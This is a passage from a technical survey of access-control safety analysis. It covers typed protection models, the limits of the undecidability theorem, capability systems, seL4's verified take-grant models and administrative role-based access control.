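| Subject | Type | Creator | Can it ever read the payroll file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | user | – | yes |
| Assistant | assistant | – | no |
| Helper | helper | – | no |
| A1 | assistant | Alice | yes |
| H1 | helper | A1 | yes |
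| H2 | helper | Assistant | no |

The existing helper is safe, but Alice can create an assistant that creates a helper and gives it the read right. Even if Alice creates 50 assistants and each creates 30 helpers, the analysis needs only A1 to represent the assistants and H1 to represent their helpers. Removing read tickets from the filter between assistants and helpers would prevent any helper from reading the file.

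Suppose that helpers can also create assistants. H1 creates an assistant, which creates a helper, which creates another assistant, and the unfolding never ends. The attenuation rule does not prevent this, because the cycle passes through two types.

We can still show that the existing helper is safe. Nobody can copy take or grant tickets, so no user can acquire a link to the existing assistant, which is the only subject that can send tickets to that helper. But if the filters also let subjects copy grant tickets, assistants in different generations could acquire different links, and this argument would fail.

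Sandhu (1992), in *Undecidability of Safety for the Schematic Protection Model with Cyclic Creates*, proved that safety is undecidable for SPM if the can-create relation may contain arbitrary cycles.

A designer can avoid the cycle by adding a type called junior assistant, which helpers can create but which cannot itself create anything. The unfolding then ends with nine subjects. Avoiding the cycle limits how many generations of subjects can descend from Alice, but each parent can still create any number of children.

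### Take-grant and Bell–LaPadula as special cases

Sandhu showed that SPM can express take-grant while keeping its safety decidable. His first version has one subject type, a filter that allows every ticket, and a create-rule that gives the parent take and grant over the child. This rule is not attenuating because the parent does not receive the same rights over itself.

To fix this, he divided subjects into an initial type, which nobody can create, and a created type. When a created subject creates another, the parent also receives take and grant over itself. This makes no difference in the worst case, because the parent's creator already holds those rights over it and could pass them on. The scheme then has only one loop, and its create-rule is attenuating. A further version adds passive subjects, with separate links for take and grant. The general SPM algorithm takes polynomial time on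 these schemes, while the dedicated take-grant search takes linear time.

Sandhu later extended the argument to the *Bell–LaPadula model*, a widely used formal model of multilevel security that, like Bishop's hierarchies, bans reading up and writing down. A subject's current level can change but cannot exceed a fixed maximum. For example, someone cleared for secret documents may work at the confidential level to write a confidential memo. Lowering the level lets the subject write to more objects but read fewer, so it loses some access, which an SPM subject never does.

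Sandhu represents each Bell–LaPadula subject by several SPM subjects, one for each level up to its maximum. These SPM subjects share ownership of any objects the original subject creates. The construction requires that objects' levels and subjects' maximum levels never change. In the version he works through, the set of subjects is fixed and the objects they create cannot create anything, so creation cannot form a cycle.

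Sandhu's constructions give the same answers to safety questions as the original system, and they also reproduce each of its changes of state as one or more changes in SPM. Matching answers alone would say little about whether two systems are equivalent, because anyone could achieve that by running the take-grant algorithm and writing its final result into an access matrix.

### Children with several parents

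Despite these results, researchers could not show that SPM was as expressive as the monotonic access matrix. According to *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992), this led Ammann and Sandhu to develop the Extended Schematic Protection Model, which lets several parents create a child together.

The EXTEND command from the undecidability proof for monotonic systems shows why it is useful to create a subject with more than one parent. In a single step, EXTEND creates a subject and links it to both the next tape cell's earlier contents and its neighbour in the new row, whereas an SPM create-rule can link a new subject to only one parent.

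The extended model has the same expressive power as the monotonic access matrix. Ammann, Lipton and Sandhu also proved that, in monotonic models, creation by several parents is strictly more powerful than creation by one. According to the lecture slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026), creation by two parents can reproduce creation by any number of parents if the designer adds a fixed number of types and rights.

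Safety for the extended model is undecidable in general, because it is undecidable for the monotonic access matrix. But according to the UC Davis slides, it is decidable for schemes whose can-create relation has no cycles apart from attenuating loops. This restriction on types gives a useful decidable class that the untyped matrix cannot describe.

### Commands with typed parameters

The Typed Access Matrix adds types directly to the 1976 model. Each parameter of a command has a type, and a create operation specifies the type of the new subject or object. The original model is essentially the special case with only two types, subject and object.

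Sandhu illustrates the model with a military policy under which the creator of a document controls who can receive the information in it. If Alice lets her assistant read the payroll file, a Trojan horse in the assistant could copy the figures into another file. Alice can instead give the assistant a right called *cread*, for "confined read", which it can use only through this command:

```
command USE_CREAD(s : ordinary, file : document, reader : confined)
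    if cread is in cell (s, file)
    then
       create subject reader of type confined
       enter read into cell (reader, file)
       enter parent into cell (s, reader)
end
```

The new subject can read the file, but no command lets a confined subject write to or create anything, so it cannot copy the figures into another file.

The safety algorithm applies to the monotonic version. Sandhu argues that this version covers many policies with revocation, because a worst-case analysis can ignore a revocation that someone can undo. For example, if Alice revokes the cread right, she can grant it again. The monotonic version cannot express a right that expires after a fixed number of uses, or a transfer in which one subject gains a right and another loses it. Modeling a transfer without the deletion gives an over-approximation in which both subjects have the right.

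The algorithm uses a *creation graph*, whose vertices are types. Whenever a command creates something, edges lead to the new type from the types of all the command's existing parameters. USE_CREAD therefore adds an edge from ordinary to confined and another from document to confined. If the graph has no cycles, safety is decidable, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Split each command that creates something under a condition into two. One creates it unconditionally, and the other checks the condition and enters the rights.
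2. Put the creating commands in an order that follows the graph, so that every command that creates a type comes before those that use it as a parent.
3. Run each creating command once for every possible combination of parents.
4. Run the remaining commands until nothing changes, then look up the answer in the matrix.

The proof resembles the one for SPM. Each future subject has a stand-in with the same *pedigree*, a record of the command that created it and the pedigrees of its parents. Sandhu says the result also extends to suitable attenuating loops, but omits the details.

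### The cost of many parameters

Sandhu describes safety for acyclic monotonic schemes as NP-hard in the size of the initial matrix, even if no command creates anything. His proof relies on the 1976 result about cliques, so the hardness again applies when the commands are part of the input. For any fixed acyclic scheme, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the matrix.

The *ternary* version of the model allows at most three parameters per command. With 100 subjects and objects, such a command has at most a million possible calls, compared with 10²⁰ for a command with ten parameters. Sandhu proves that safety for acyclic ternary schemes takes polynomial time in the size of the initial matrix.

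The ternary version can express everything the full monotonic version can. But translating an acyclic scheme into ternary form may introduce cycles or make the scheme much larger, so the translation does not provide a fast algorithm for all acyclic schemes. Limiting commands to two parameters would make the model strictly weaker, because a command could no longer create a child of two existing parents.

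Unfolding can produce a very large number of subjects even with three parameters. If any two subjects of one type can jointly create a subject of the next type, with one child for each ordered pair of parents, ten subjects could have 100 children, 10,000 grandchildren and 100 million great-grandchildren. The number is still polynomial in the number of initial subjects, but the exponent doubles with every generation.

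### Types that can change

Permanent types are inconvenient when people change jobs or documents are declassified. Soshi (2000), in *Safety Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix Model*, lets an object's type change. His model can also describe some systems that allow deletion and still have decidable safety. Roughly, safety is decidable if the graph of creations and type changes has no cycle that includes a step from parent to child. In the office, promoting a helper to assistant would create such a cycle, because the promoted helper could create another helper, who could also be promoted.

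Usage control models generalise types further by basing access decisions on attributes that may change. Rajkumar and Sandhu studied a model that checks these attributes before allowing access. In *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains*, they proved that safety is decidable if each attribute has finitely many possible values, even if subjects can create objects without limit. But according to their *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Identifier Attribute Domains*, one attribute with infinitely many values is enough to make safety undecidable, even without creation.

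### The models compared

In the table below, a *scheme* means the types and rules of a system without its starting state.

| Model | Restriction | Is safety decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access matrix | none | no | – |
| Monotonic access matrix | no deletion | no | – |
| Schematic Protection Model | none on cycles of creation | no | – |
| Schematic Protection Model | no cycles except attenuating loops | yes | polynomial in the number of initial subjects, but may be exponential in the number of types |
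| Extended Schematic Protection Model | no cycles except attenuating loops | yes | polynomial for a fixed scheme |
| Typed Access Matrix | no deletion and no cycles of creation | yes | NP-hard if the commands are part of the input |
| Ternary Typed Access Matrix | no deletion, no cycles of creation and at most three parameters per command | yes | polynomial in the size of the initial matrix for a fixed scheme |
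| Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix | roughly, no cycle that includes a creation | yes | NP-hard even without creation |
| Take-grant | four fixed rules | yes | linear in the size of the graph |

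## What the undecidability theorem does and does not show

Whether safety is decidable depends on the rules for changing rights. The 1976 theorem covers every possible set of rules at once, so on its own it settles little about any particular set. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that the theorem shows only that it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design rules with undecidable safety. They note that readers often take it to mean that nobody can ever calculate how far rights may spread.

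### "Nobody can prove a real system safe"

The theorem's stronger version, in which one fixed set of commands simulates a universal Turing machine, gives this claim some support. No procedure can list all the safe starting states of that system. But a program can list every state that a formal proof system proves safe by listing its proofs. Any formal proof system that proves only true statements must therefore miss some safe states, though a stronger one might cover more of them.

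However, those states belong to a system built to run arbitrary computations. Harrison and colleagues reject the general claim by comparing protection systems to grammars. Ambiguity is undecidable in general, but someone can still write a grammar for Algol, an early programming language, and prove that it is unambiguous.

Their own model of Unix file protection allows a similarly short proof. Each file can carry two marks, "owner may read" and "anyone may read", and only the file's owner can add either. A user can read a file if it is marked "anyone may read", or if it is marked "owner may read" and the user owns it. Only the command that creates a file enters the own right. So if Alice creates a file and never marks it "anyone may read", nobody else can ever read it, however many more files the system creates.

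The 1976 algorithm handles only commands with one operation, so it does not cover this system, where the command that creates a file has two. The proof still holds, but only for the model, which leaves out the Unix "superuser".

Unlike a proof about a single grammar, the LR(k) test works for a large class of grammars. A grammar that passes is unambiguous, but one that fails may be unambiguous too. Harrison and colleagues found no equally useful test for protection systems. They wrote, however, that their theorem should not discourage people trying to verify operating systems, who had undoubtedly realised that they must work on restricted or individual cases. The theorem does rule out a single program that could certify every safe system.

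### "Real systems are finite, so the theorem is irrelevant"

Every computer has limited storage, and safety is decidable when the number of subjects and objects is limited. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, even when commands cannot create subjects or objects. Harrison and colleagues add that there must be protection systems for which safety is decidable but arbitrarily hard to compute, because some computable functions are arbitrarily hard.

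A safety answer that relies on a storage limit can also change when the limit does. Suppose a protection system imitates a Turing machine that enters qf only on reaching its 61st tape cell. The right qf cannot leak on a computer with room for 60 subjects, but it can if someone adds memory. Administrators would therefore have to repeat the safety proof after adding storage, which few would expect.

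A proof that allows unlimited creation avoids this problem. Any sequence of commands possible on a small computer is also possible on an unlimited one, so a system that is safe without a limit is safe at every size. The take-grant test can establish safety without a limit.

### "Safety is undecidable in discretionary access control"

Li and Tripunitara give two reasons for not equating discretionary access control (DAC) with the model in the 1976 paper. They agree that keeping one's own objects "under control", as the paper informally describes safety, is an appropriate goal for DAC. This description and the paper's main examples, which involve owners who share files, help explain why people apply the theorem to DAC.

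They start from a guide by the US National Computer Security Center, which describes discretionary access control (DAC) as letting users specify what access others have to information under their control. They infer that DAC requires users to control resources and particular users to initiate the changes. The 1976 model also includes systems that don't meet these requirements, so its undecidability theorem need not hold for DAC.

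Their second reason is that the 1976 model cannot express some DAC rules, such as the transfer of everything a deleted subject owned.

The first reason is enough to show that the inference fails. The second is weaker, because rules that go beyond the 1976 model could make safety harder to decide rather than easier. The evidence that safety is decidable comes from Li and Tripunitara's algorithm for the Graham–Denning scheme. They claim decidability only for existing general DAC schemes. The guide's description does not limit what other commands a designer may add, so a future scheme could fit that description and still have undecidable safety.

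### "New models should have decidable safety by design"

Harrison and colleagues ended their paper by asking which features make safety undecidable, and whether natural restrictions could make it decidable. Sandhu's typed models are one answer. If a model limits which types can create which others, a single algorithm can decide safety for every policy within that limit, so designers do not need a new proof for each policy.

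Solworth and Sloan made a stronger case for new models. Li and Tripunitara quote them as claiming that every published general model either could not represent the full range of DAC or had an undecidable safety problem. If that were true, anyone who wanted the full range of DAC with decidable safety would need a new model.

Li and Tripunitara reply that their algorithm works, with minor changes, for the DAC schemes that Solworth and Sloan used as examples. They conclude that nobody needs to invent new DAC schemes with decidable safety as the primary goal. Solworth and Sloan's new scheme also seemed unable to guarantee that each object has exactly one owner, so achieving decidable safety meant losing a policy that simpler schemes already enforced.

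This reply does not apply to Sandhu's models, which can express policies that go beyond ownership, such as a confined read right that lets a program read a file but not copy it elsewhere. The Graham–Denning algorithm cannot check such a policy, so the policy's designer needs either a restricted model or a separate proof.

The theorem therefore gives designers a reason to look for a safety test before they adopt new rules. It does not show that they need a new model, or that any decidable model is adequate. Harrison and colleagues warned that the procedures for some decidable cases are probably too slow to be useful.

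### "Capability systems can be analysed and access control lists cannot"

An *access control list* belongs to an object and names the subjects that may use it. A *capability* belongs to a subject, identifies an object and gives the right to use it. Harrison and colleagues point out that a column of their matrix is like an access control list, and a row is like a list of capabilities.

The Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman theorem applies however a computer stores the access matrix. For the protection system that imitates a Turing machine, safety remains undecidable even if each subject keeps its own row as a list of capabilities. Take-grant has a linear-time safety test, but it is only one set of rules for capabilities. The Graham–Denning scheme, in which owners control access to their objects, also has a fast safety test, and a computer could store its matrix by row or by column.

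The capability advocates' best reply comes from Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), who argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the matrix, as usually taught, leaves out the rules for changing rights, which differ between the two kinds of system. In an *object-capability* system, Alice can give the helper access to a file only if she already has access to both the file and the helper. The rules themselves therefore impose the restriction that makes analysis easy.

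Their comparison also includes SPKI, a system of signed certificates that state which resource the holder may use and how. Like capabilities, the certificates stay with the subject, but a holder may give a copy to anyone.

| System | Where it keeps rights | Who can receive a right |
|---|---|---|
| Typical access control lists | with the object | anyone the list's editor can name |
| SPKI certificates | with the subject | anyone |
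| Object capabilities | with the subject | only subjects the giver can already reach |

SPKI and object capabilities keep rights in the same place, but only object capabilities restrict who can receive them. In Miller and Shapiro's phrase, "only connectivity begets connectivity", so two unconnected parts of an object-capability system can never become connected, for much the same reason as in take-grant.

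Suppose Alice owns the payroll file, nobody trusts her, and no path connects her to the helper. She can still give the helper the read right under the Graham–Denning rules, because they require only that the helper exist, but she can't under object-capability rules. Both answers are quick to compute, and the advantage of object capabilities here is that the answer is more often "safe".

A designer could add a similar rule to access control lists. CONFER_read, for instance, could also require the owner to hold a right called *contact* over the recipient. If contact could spread only between subjects that already had a connection, these lists would confine rights too.

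Another practical limitation of lists is that they have to name subjects, and those names are hard to keep up to date for programs that start and stop all the time. Most systems therefore use one name for each user account, so all of Alice's programs share her rights. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access control list system that treated individual running programs as separate subjects, whereas all capability systems did.

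Not every capability system guarantees confinement, though. Miller and colleagues discuss an attack that Boebert described in 1984. Alice works at the lower of two security levels and Bob at the higher, and each level has a segment of memory. Bob may read the lower segment but must not write to it, because he could then copy secrets there. Alice stores her own capability to write to the lower segment inside that segment. Bob reads the capability and can then write to the segment too.

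The attack works only if the system treats capabilities as ordinary data. Miller and colleagues prevent it by separating the rights to read and write data from the rights to read and write capabilities, and by letting only data cross between levels. In take-grant terms, Alice had grant over the segment and Bob had take, which together formed the bridge `t→ g←`. Separating the rights removes this bridge because it leaves Bob with only an inert read right.

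This separation is harder to maintain between computers, because a network carries only data. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes a protocol that represents each shared object by a random number that nobody can feasibly guess. Someone can learn the number only from someone who knows it and can communicate with them, so access still spreads only along existing connections. A dishonest machine can misuse every reference its objects hold, so an analyst should treat all of those objects as conspirators.

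Capability advocates also argue that an analysis should cover authority as well as permission. Miller and Shapiro use two Unix commands that copy a file to illustrate how much authority a program needs. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, cp receives only the file names, so it needs the user's power to open any file. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to cat, which needs no other access. Widely used systems still run cat with all the user's rights, but an object-capability system could give it only those two files.

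Authority also depends on what programs do with their permissions. Miller and Shapiro distinguish an upper bound on authority based only on who holds which permissions from a tighter one based also on the code of some programs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Miller's informal definitions of permission and authority and relates the different bounds to one another.

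Even under object-capability rules, safety becomes undecidable again if the analysis considers program code. Suppose one of Alice's programs will give the helper a capability for the payroll file when a certain computation finishes. To predict whether the helper will receive it, we must predict whether the computation will finish, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Capability rules make it easy to calculate what could happen if programs did everything the rules allow, but not what the programs will actually do.

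### "An over-approximation is enough"

An over-approximation can be good enough for deciding whether to grant a right. It gives what Miller and Shapiro call a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If the answer is no, Alice can grant the right without knowing exactly what every program would do. The LR(k) test is useful for the same reason, since compiler writers can choose grammars that pass.

Ignoring deletions simplifies an analysis, but Tripunitara and Li point out that it can miss leaks if regaining a lost right counts as a leak. It can also miss leaks if commands test for the absence of a right, as in Next Generation Access Control, because deleting a right may allow a later command to run.

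Ignoring deletions still leaves safety undecidable in general, so an analyst may have to simplify further. Keeping only one test in each command makes safety decidable, but can produce many false alarms. Suppose Alice can read the payroll file, the helper has the take right over the assistant, the assistant has no rights, and TAKE_read is the only command.

| Tests kept in TAKE_read | Can the helper gain the right to read the payroll file? |
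|---|---|
| both | no |
| only whether someone can already read the file | yes, because anyone can now copy Alice's right |
| only whether the taker has take over someone | yes, because having take over the assistant now gives access to every file |

Both simplified versions miss no leaks, but they report one that cannot happen. Missing no leaks is not enough to make an analysis useful, since one that always returns "maybe" also misses none.

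An analyst can use one program that over-approximates the possible leaks and another that searches for actual ones. If the first finds no possible leak, the system is safe, and if the second finds a leak, it is unsafe. Some cases may remain unsettled. No improvement to either program can eliminate all such cases for access-matrix systems in general, because the two together would then decide safety, which is undecidable.

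False alarms can also mislead designers. According to Miller and Shapiro, formal security research assumed for 30 years that every program was hostile, and this assumption produced "proofs" that capability systems could not enforce policies that working systems already enforced. Miller and colleagues say that such mistaken beliefs led people to avoid capabilities, or to add access checks to solve problems that did not exist.

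Revocation was one of the supposedly impossible policies. If Alice gives the helper a capability for the payroll file, she cannot take it back. But she can give the helper a capability for a small program called a *forwarder* instead, which passes the helper's requests on to the file until she tells it to stop. After that, the helper may still have copies of what it has already read, but it cannot read later changes.

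An analyst who treats every program as hostile will miss this protection, because the forwarder can reach the file and might give the helper a capability for it. Taking the forwarder's code into account can rule this out, as long as Alice does not give the helper direct access herself. The analyst needs to check only the forwarder, which is short, and can still treat the helper as hostile.

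## Machine-checked take-grant models of capability kernels

Operating systems have their own operations for changing rights, and these need not match the four take-grant rules. In his doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, Bishop asked whether the model could still be useful for such systems. He proposed three extensions and used them to model reference monitors, which check every request to use a resource. He also examined an existing system for security weaknesses and worked out how to fix them. He concluded that, with the proper extensions, the model can reveal flaws in existing systems.

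Proving that a system has no such flaws is harder. In a later report, Bishop calls a system *secure* only if its model is safe and its code implements the model correctly. He writes that proofs of security are much rarer than analyses of safety because implementations are so hard to prove correct. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, tried to prove both the safety of its model and the correctness of its code.

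### The rules of seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which provides only basic services, such as memory and message passing, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Programs can use these services only through capabilities, which the kernel stores where programs cannot tamper with them.

In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone modelled how these capabilities can spread and proved theorems about the model in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. To their knowledge, theirs was the first machine-checked proof about a take-grant model.

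Their model differs from classical take-grant in several ways:

| | Classical take-grant | seL4 model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | subjects only | any *entity*, with no division into subjects and objects |
| Moving a right | take or grant | grant only |
| Creating something | any subject can | the creator needs a create right over unused memory, and grant over the entity that will hold the new capability |
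| Removing rights | some or all of the rights on one edge | a whole capability, or everything derived from it |

The create right connects safety to memory use. Capabilities control all memory that the kernel does not reserve for itself at startup, so a limit on the capabilities a program can gain also limits the memory it can use.

### A bound computed from the initial state

Elkaduwe and colleagues call two entities *connected* if either has grant over the other. Two entities belong to the same *subsystem* if a chain of connections joins them. Subsystems resemble the islands of classical take-grant.

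The direction of a grant right rarely matters because an entity can have grant over itself. If Alice has grant over both the assistant and herself, she can give the assistant a copy of her grant right over herself. The assistant can then pass rights back to her without the mailbox that classical take-grant requires.

The first theorem of Elkaduwe and colleagues states that if no chain joins two existing entities, neither can ever pass a capability to the other. They proved it by checking each operation. Reading and writing do not affect capabilities, and removing a capability cannot create a connection. Granting can connect two entities only if a chain already joined them.

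Creation was the difficult case, because a new entity might complete a chain between two old ones. Elkaduwe and colleagues showed that the creator can replace the new entity in any such chain. Proofs for other models often move all create steps to the beginning, but this would lose generality in seL4, where a program may only later receive the right to create entities. The proof is about 2,000 lines of Isabelle.

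This theorem does not directly cover entities that do not exist yet, so someone relying on it might have to repeat the check as the system grows. A second theorem avoids this by covering whole subsystems, including whatever they create later. The rights that a subsystem's members together hold over an existing entity can never exceed those they hold at the start, so a single calculation on the initial state gives a permanent bound.

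For example, suppose Alice can read the payroll file, and the assistant has grant over the helper. The bound depends on Alice's right over the assistant:

| Alice's right over the assistant | Helper's subsystem | Most the helper can ever gain over the payroll file |
|---|---|---|
| grant | helper, assistant, Alice | read |
| write | helper, assistant | nothing |

With write, Alice can send the assistant data, including the payroll figures, but never a capability.

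The test can give false alarms. If nobody holds a capability for Alice, nobody can ever pass her a right, but the test still puts her in the assistant's subsystem if she has grant over the assistant. Elkaduwe and colleagues proved that the test misses no leaks and argued informally that it is exact for the vast majority of systems. They expect the exceptions to be small, static systems that are easy to analyse.

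### Building isolated components

When seL4 starts, one program, the resource manager, holds all the rights. In the main example of Elkaduwe and colleagues, the resource manager sets up two isolated components in 14 operations. It creates an entity for each component and another for each component's memory, then gives each component a grant right over itself, a create right over its own memory and a write right over the other component.

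At this point, both components belong to one subsystem, because the manager has grant over each. The manager then removes its own capabilities for them and exits. From then on, neither component can gain any right over the other's memory, although they can still exchange messages.

### Shared storage and reused names

Several threads in seL4 can share the storage that holds their capabilities. Suppose Alice has grant over the assistant but not over the helper, and the assistant and the helper share storage. Any capability she gives the assistant is then immediately available to the helper.

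An analyst could represent the capability storage that the assistant and the helper share by giving each a grant right over the other. Boyton (2009), in *A Verified Shared Capability Model*, accepts the reasoning behind this approach but finds that it makes the model hard to relate to the kernel, so he adds a *store* right over storage instead. An entity holds every capability in the storage it can reach through store rights, and two entities that can reach the same storage count as connected.

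Boyton also added an operation that deletes entities, which required changing the theorems. Suppose two entities are unconnected, and the kernel deletes one of them. The other may then create a new entity in the same memory, under the same name, and hold every right over it. It has gained no rights over the original entity, but a theorem that identifies entities by name would be false. Boyton's bound therefore applies only while the entities continue to exist.

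His proof is about 3,000 lines long. It also shows that if programs cannot now use read and write rights to pass information from one subsystem to another, even through intermediaries, they never will be able to while the entities concerned exist.

### From the model to the kernel's code

To apply these theorems to the kernel, the developers needed a proof of *refinement*, which matches every kernel operation to one or more operations in the model and shows that their effects agree. For instance, moving a capability corresponds to a grant followed by a remove. Elkaduwe and colleagues only sketched this proof. Boyton planned to connect his model to a detailed specification of the kernel, which other proofs would connect to the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

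Boyton's refinement proof was still incomplete in 2009, but it had already exposed a security flaw in an early specification, which the developers fixed. The kernel checked a thread's authority at the start of a grant but did not recheck it after an interruption. If another program revoked that authority during the interruption, the grant would still complete.

The take-grant proofs never became part of the proof about the code. A reply in the seL4 forum thread *Secure Access Controller Artifacts* describes them as disconnected from the other seL4 proofs and "more a conceptual exploration". The evidence about the real kernel comes from *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, in which Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved limits on what programs can modify and how their authority can spread. These limits hold for the C code.

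Sewell and colleagues start from a policy, a graph that groups the system's objects into components and lists the rights that each component may have over others. They prove that if the current state complies with the policy, the running component cannot gain authority beyond what the policy allows. The theorem requires the policy to meet certain conditions, one of which is that the running component may exchange capabilities only within itself, much as rights stay within a subsystem in the take-grant model.

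One of their examples is a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks without letting information flow between them. A router running a full copy of Linux handles the traffic. A small manager has access to both networks, and when the user switches between them, the manager destroys the router and starts a fresh one. With the theorem, they can prove a limit on what the router can modify without checking millions of lines of Linux code.

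The theorem does not cover the manager, because the manager's rights violate the conditions on the policy. The kernel would allow the manager to connect the two networks by misusing rights it properly holds, so someone has to verify the manager's code.

A proof about code also needs maintenance when the code changes. In *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe keeping the seL4 proofs up to date for almost a decade.

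### Assumptions about how programs behave

Classical take-grant can describe a program only as active or passive. In *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems*, Spiessens and Van Roy extended it to describe programs that do not use all their rights. Their test case is the "caretaker", a forwarder like the one that lets Alice revoke the helper's access to a file.

In an office version of their example, Alice lets the helper use an archive program through a forwarder. The archive may give the helper a capability for a logging program, but the helper must never get a capability for the archive itself, because Alice could not revoke that capability.

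In classical take-grant, the helper needs take or grant over the forwarder to receive any capability through it. The forwarder is active and has access to the archive, so the can.share test then shows that the helper can gain access too. This is a false alarm, because the forwarder's code never passes that capability on.

Spiessens and Van Roy replace the take, grant, read and write rights with a single access right, which lets one program call another. The behaviour of both programs determines what passes between them. Each behaviour consists of giving or receiving either capabilities or data, while either making or answering a call. That makes eight behaviours, and a program can have any subset of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 types of program.

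Even this was not enough, because a forwarder that could give away any capability could also give away the one for the archive. They therefore added relay behaviours for programs that pass on only capabilities they receive from others, never those they held at the start.

| Analysis | Can the helper gain access to the logging program? | Can it gain access to the archive? |
|---|---|---|
| Take-grant, if the helper has only read and write over the forwarder | no | no |
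| Take-grant, if the helper has take or grant over the forwarder | yes | yes |
| Model with relay behaviours | yes | no |

Only the last row matches Alice's design. The analysis still treats the helper and the logging program as hostile. It makes assumptions only about Alice, the forwarder and the archive, which must not give out a capability for itself.

A further version describes behaviour as rules with conditions. For example, Alice gives X access to Y only if X is the helper and Y is the forwarder. Programs can gain knowledge and access under these rules but never lose them, and only finitely many facts are possible, so the calculation always ends. However, the model cannot directly represent a forwarder that stops working when Alice revokes access, so Spiessens and Van Roy propose using separate subjects for the forwarder before and after revocation.

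The analysis can finish even when programs create other programs. Spiessens and Van Roy proved that an analyst can ignore creation after giving each parent access to itself and all the behaviours of its possible descendants. Their proof covers the model with eight fixed behaviours, and they expected it to extend to conditional rules.

In *Patterns of safe collaboration*, Spiessens later developed a language for describing such arrangements and a program, SCOLLAR, for checking them. In *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, Murray (2010) instead described them in CSP, a notation for interacting processes, and checked them with an existing automatic tool.

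The new test avoids these false alarms by relying on assumptions about the forwarder's code, so its "no" may be wrong if the code behaves differently, whereas the classical test's "no" holds whatever the programs do. Assumptions about data are easy to get wrong, because a program can reveal information just by reporting an error. Spiessens and Van Roy therefore advise treating any program that others can call as able to receive and reveal data, unless its programmer has taken precautions against this.

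### Hidden channels and wrong initial states

Programs can also communicate without using any right that the model records. One program might signal to another by varying how long it keeps the processor busy. Elkaduwe and colleagues exclude such timing channels, along with physical attacks on the hardware, and believe that no kernel can prevent all timing channels on ordinary hardware. Boyton's theorem about information also does not cover covert storage channels, or a program that reveals a secret by making a visible decision that depends on it.

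The bounds also depend on the initial state. In the example with two isolated components, a mistake in the resource manager could give one component a grant right over the other, which would make them a single subsystem. Elkaduwe and colleagues reduce this risk with a specification language that cannot express such a connection. But a compiler still has to translate the specification into kernel operations, and the resource manager has to carry them out correctly.

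Sewell and colleagues left certification of the initial set-up to future work. In his doctoral thesis, *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel*, Boyton notes that most systems still relied on hand-written code to set up the initial state. He built a formally verified program that reads a description of the desired state, creates the components and gives them their capabilities. The description can still be wrong, for instance if it gives the helper a right that Alice never meant it to have.

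## Administrative role-based access control: complexity and tool experiments

Even a correct initial state soon changes, because administrators adjust access as people join a company, change jobs and leave. *Role-based access control* (RBAC) simplifies this work by attaching permissions to roles, such as clerk or surgeon. Each user has the permissions of every role they belong to. *Administrative* role-based access control (ARBAC), which Sandhu and others published in 1999, adds rules about which administrators may put users into which roles.

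Most research on ARBAC concerns changes to users' roles. *MOHAWK* (Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues, 2013) reports that users' roles change most often, the permissions of a role less often, and the relations between roles rarely.

### Gaining a role and then losing it

A *can-assign* rule names an administrative role, a condition and a target role. The condition lists roles the user must already have (positive conditions) and roles the user must not have (negative conditions). A *can-revoke* rule names only an administrative role and a target role, because ARBAC's designers regarded taking a role away as inherently safe.

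The safety question is whether administrators can ever bring a given user into a given role. The University of Southampton, which hosts one of the analysis tools, notes that questions about privilege escalation and conflicts of interest reduce to this one.

Suppose an office has two administrative roles, Personnel and Finance, and members of the Payroll role can read the payroll file. The office has four rules:

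| Rule | Who may use it | Condition on the user | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personnel | none | adds Trainee |
| 2 | Personnel | has Trainee | adds Clerk |
| 3 | Finance | has Clerk, lacks Trainee | adds Payroll |
| 4 | Personnel | none | removes Trainee |

Bob starts with no roles, and the shortest way into Payroll takes four steps:

| Step | Rule | Bob's roles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Trainee |
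| 2 | 2 | Trainee, Clerk |
| 3 | 4 | Clerk |
| 4 | 3 | Clerk, Payroll |

Bob has to become a trainee to get the Clerk role, then stop being one to get the Payroll role. Without rule 4 he could never get Payroll, so an analysis that ignored revocations would miss this leak. Ignoring deletions is safer in the 1976 access-matrix model, which has no negative conditions.

Rule 3 also fails to keep trainees out of Payroll. Once Bob has the Payroll role, Personnel can use rule 1 to make him a trainee again.

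Such paths are easy to overlook, even in a small policy. In Jayaraman and colleagues' main example, a nine-rule policy, Bob belongs to both Accounts and Audit. Only members of Accounts who are not in Audit can join Finance, and only members of Finance can join the budget committee. The rules let an administrator remove Bob from Audit, add him to Finance and then add him to the committee. Yet Jayaraman and colleagues write that Bob cannot join the committee under these rules, before introducing an error for their tool to find.

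### Trusted administrators

As far as Jayaraman and colleagues know, Li and Tripunitara were the first to study this kind of question for ARBAC. Their *security analysis* excludes changes that trusted users start, as does their later test for discretionary access control.

If the members of each administrative role are fixed, the analyst can cross out every rule that only trusted administrators can use. Suppose Alice is the only member of Finance. If the analyst trusts her, rule 3 disappears and Bob can never reach Payroll. If the analyst trusts everyone in Personnel instead, rules 1, 2 and 4 disappear. Bob then cannot reach Payroll if he starts with no roles, but he can if he is already a clerk and is not a trainee.

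Crossing out rules is unreliable if administrators can appoint other administrators. An untrusted administrator might add an accomplice to Finance, and someone the analyst does not trust could then use rule 3.

### A finite problem that is still hard

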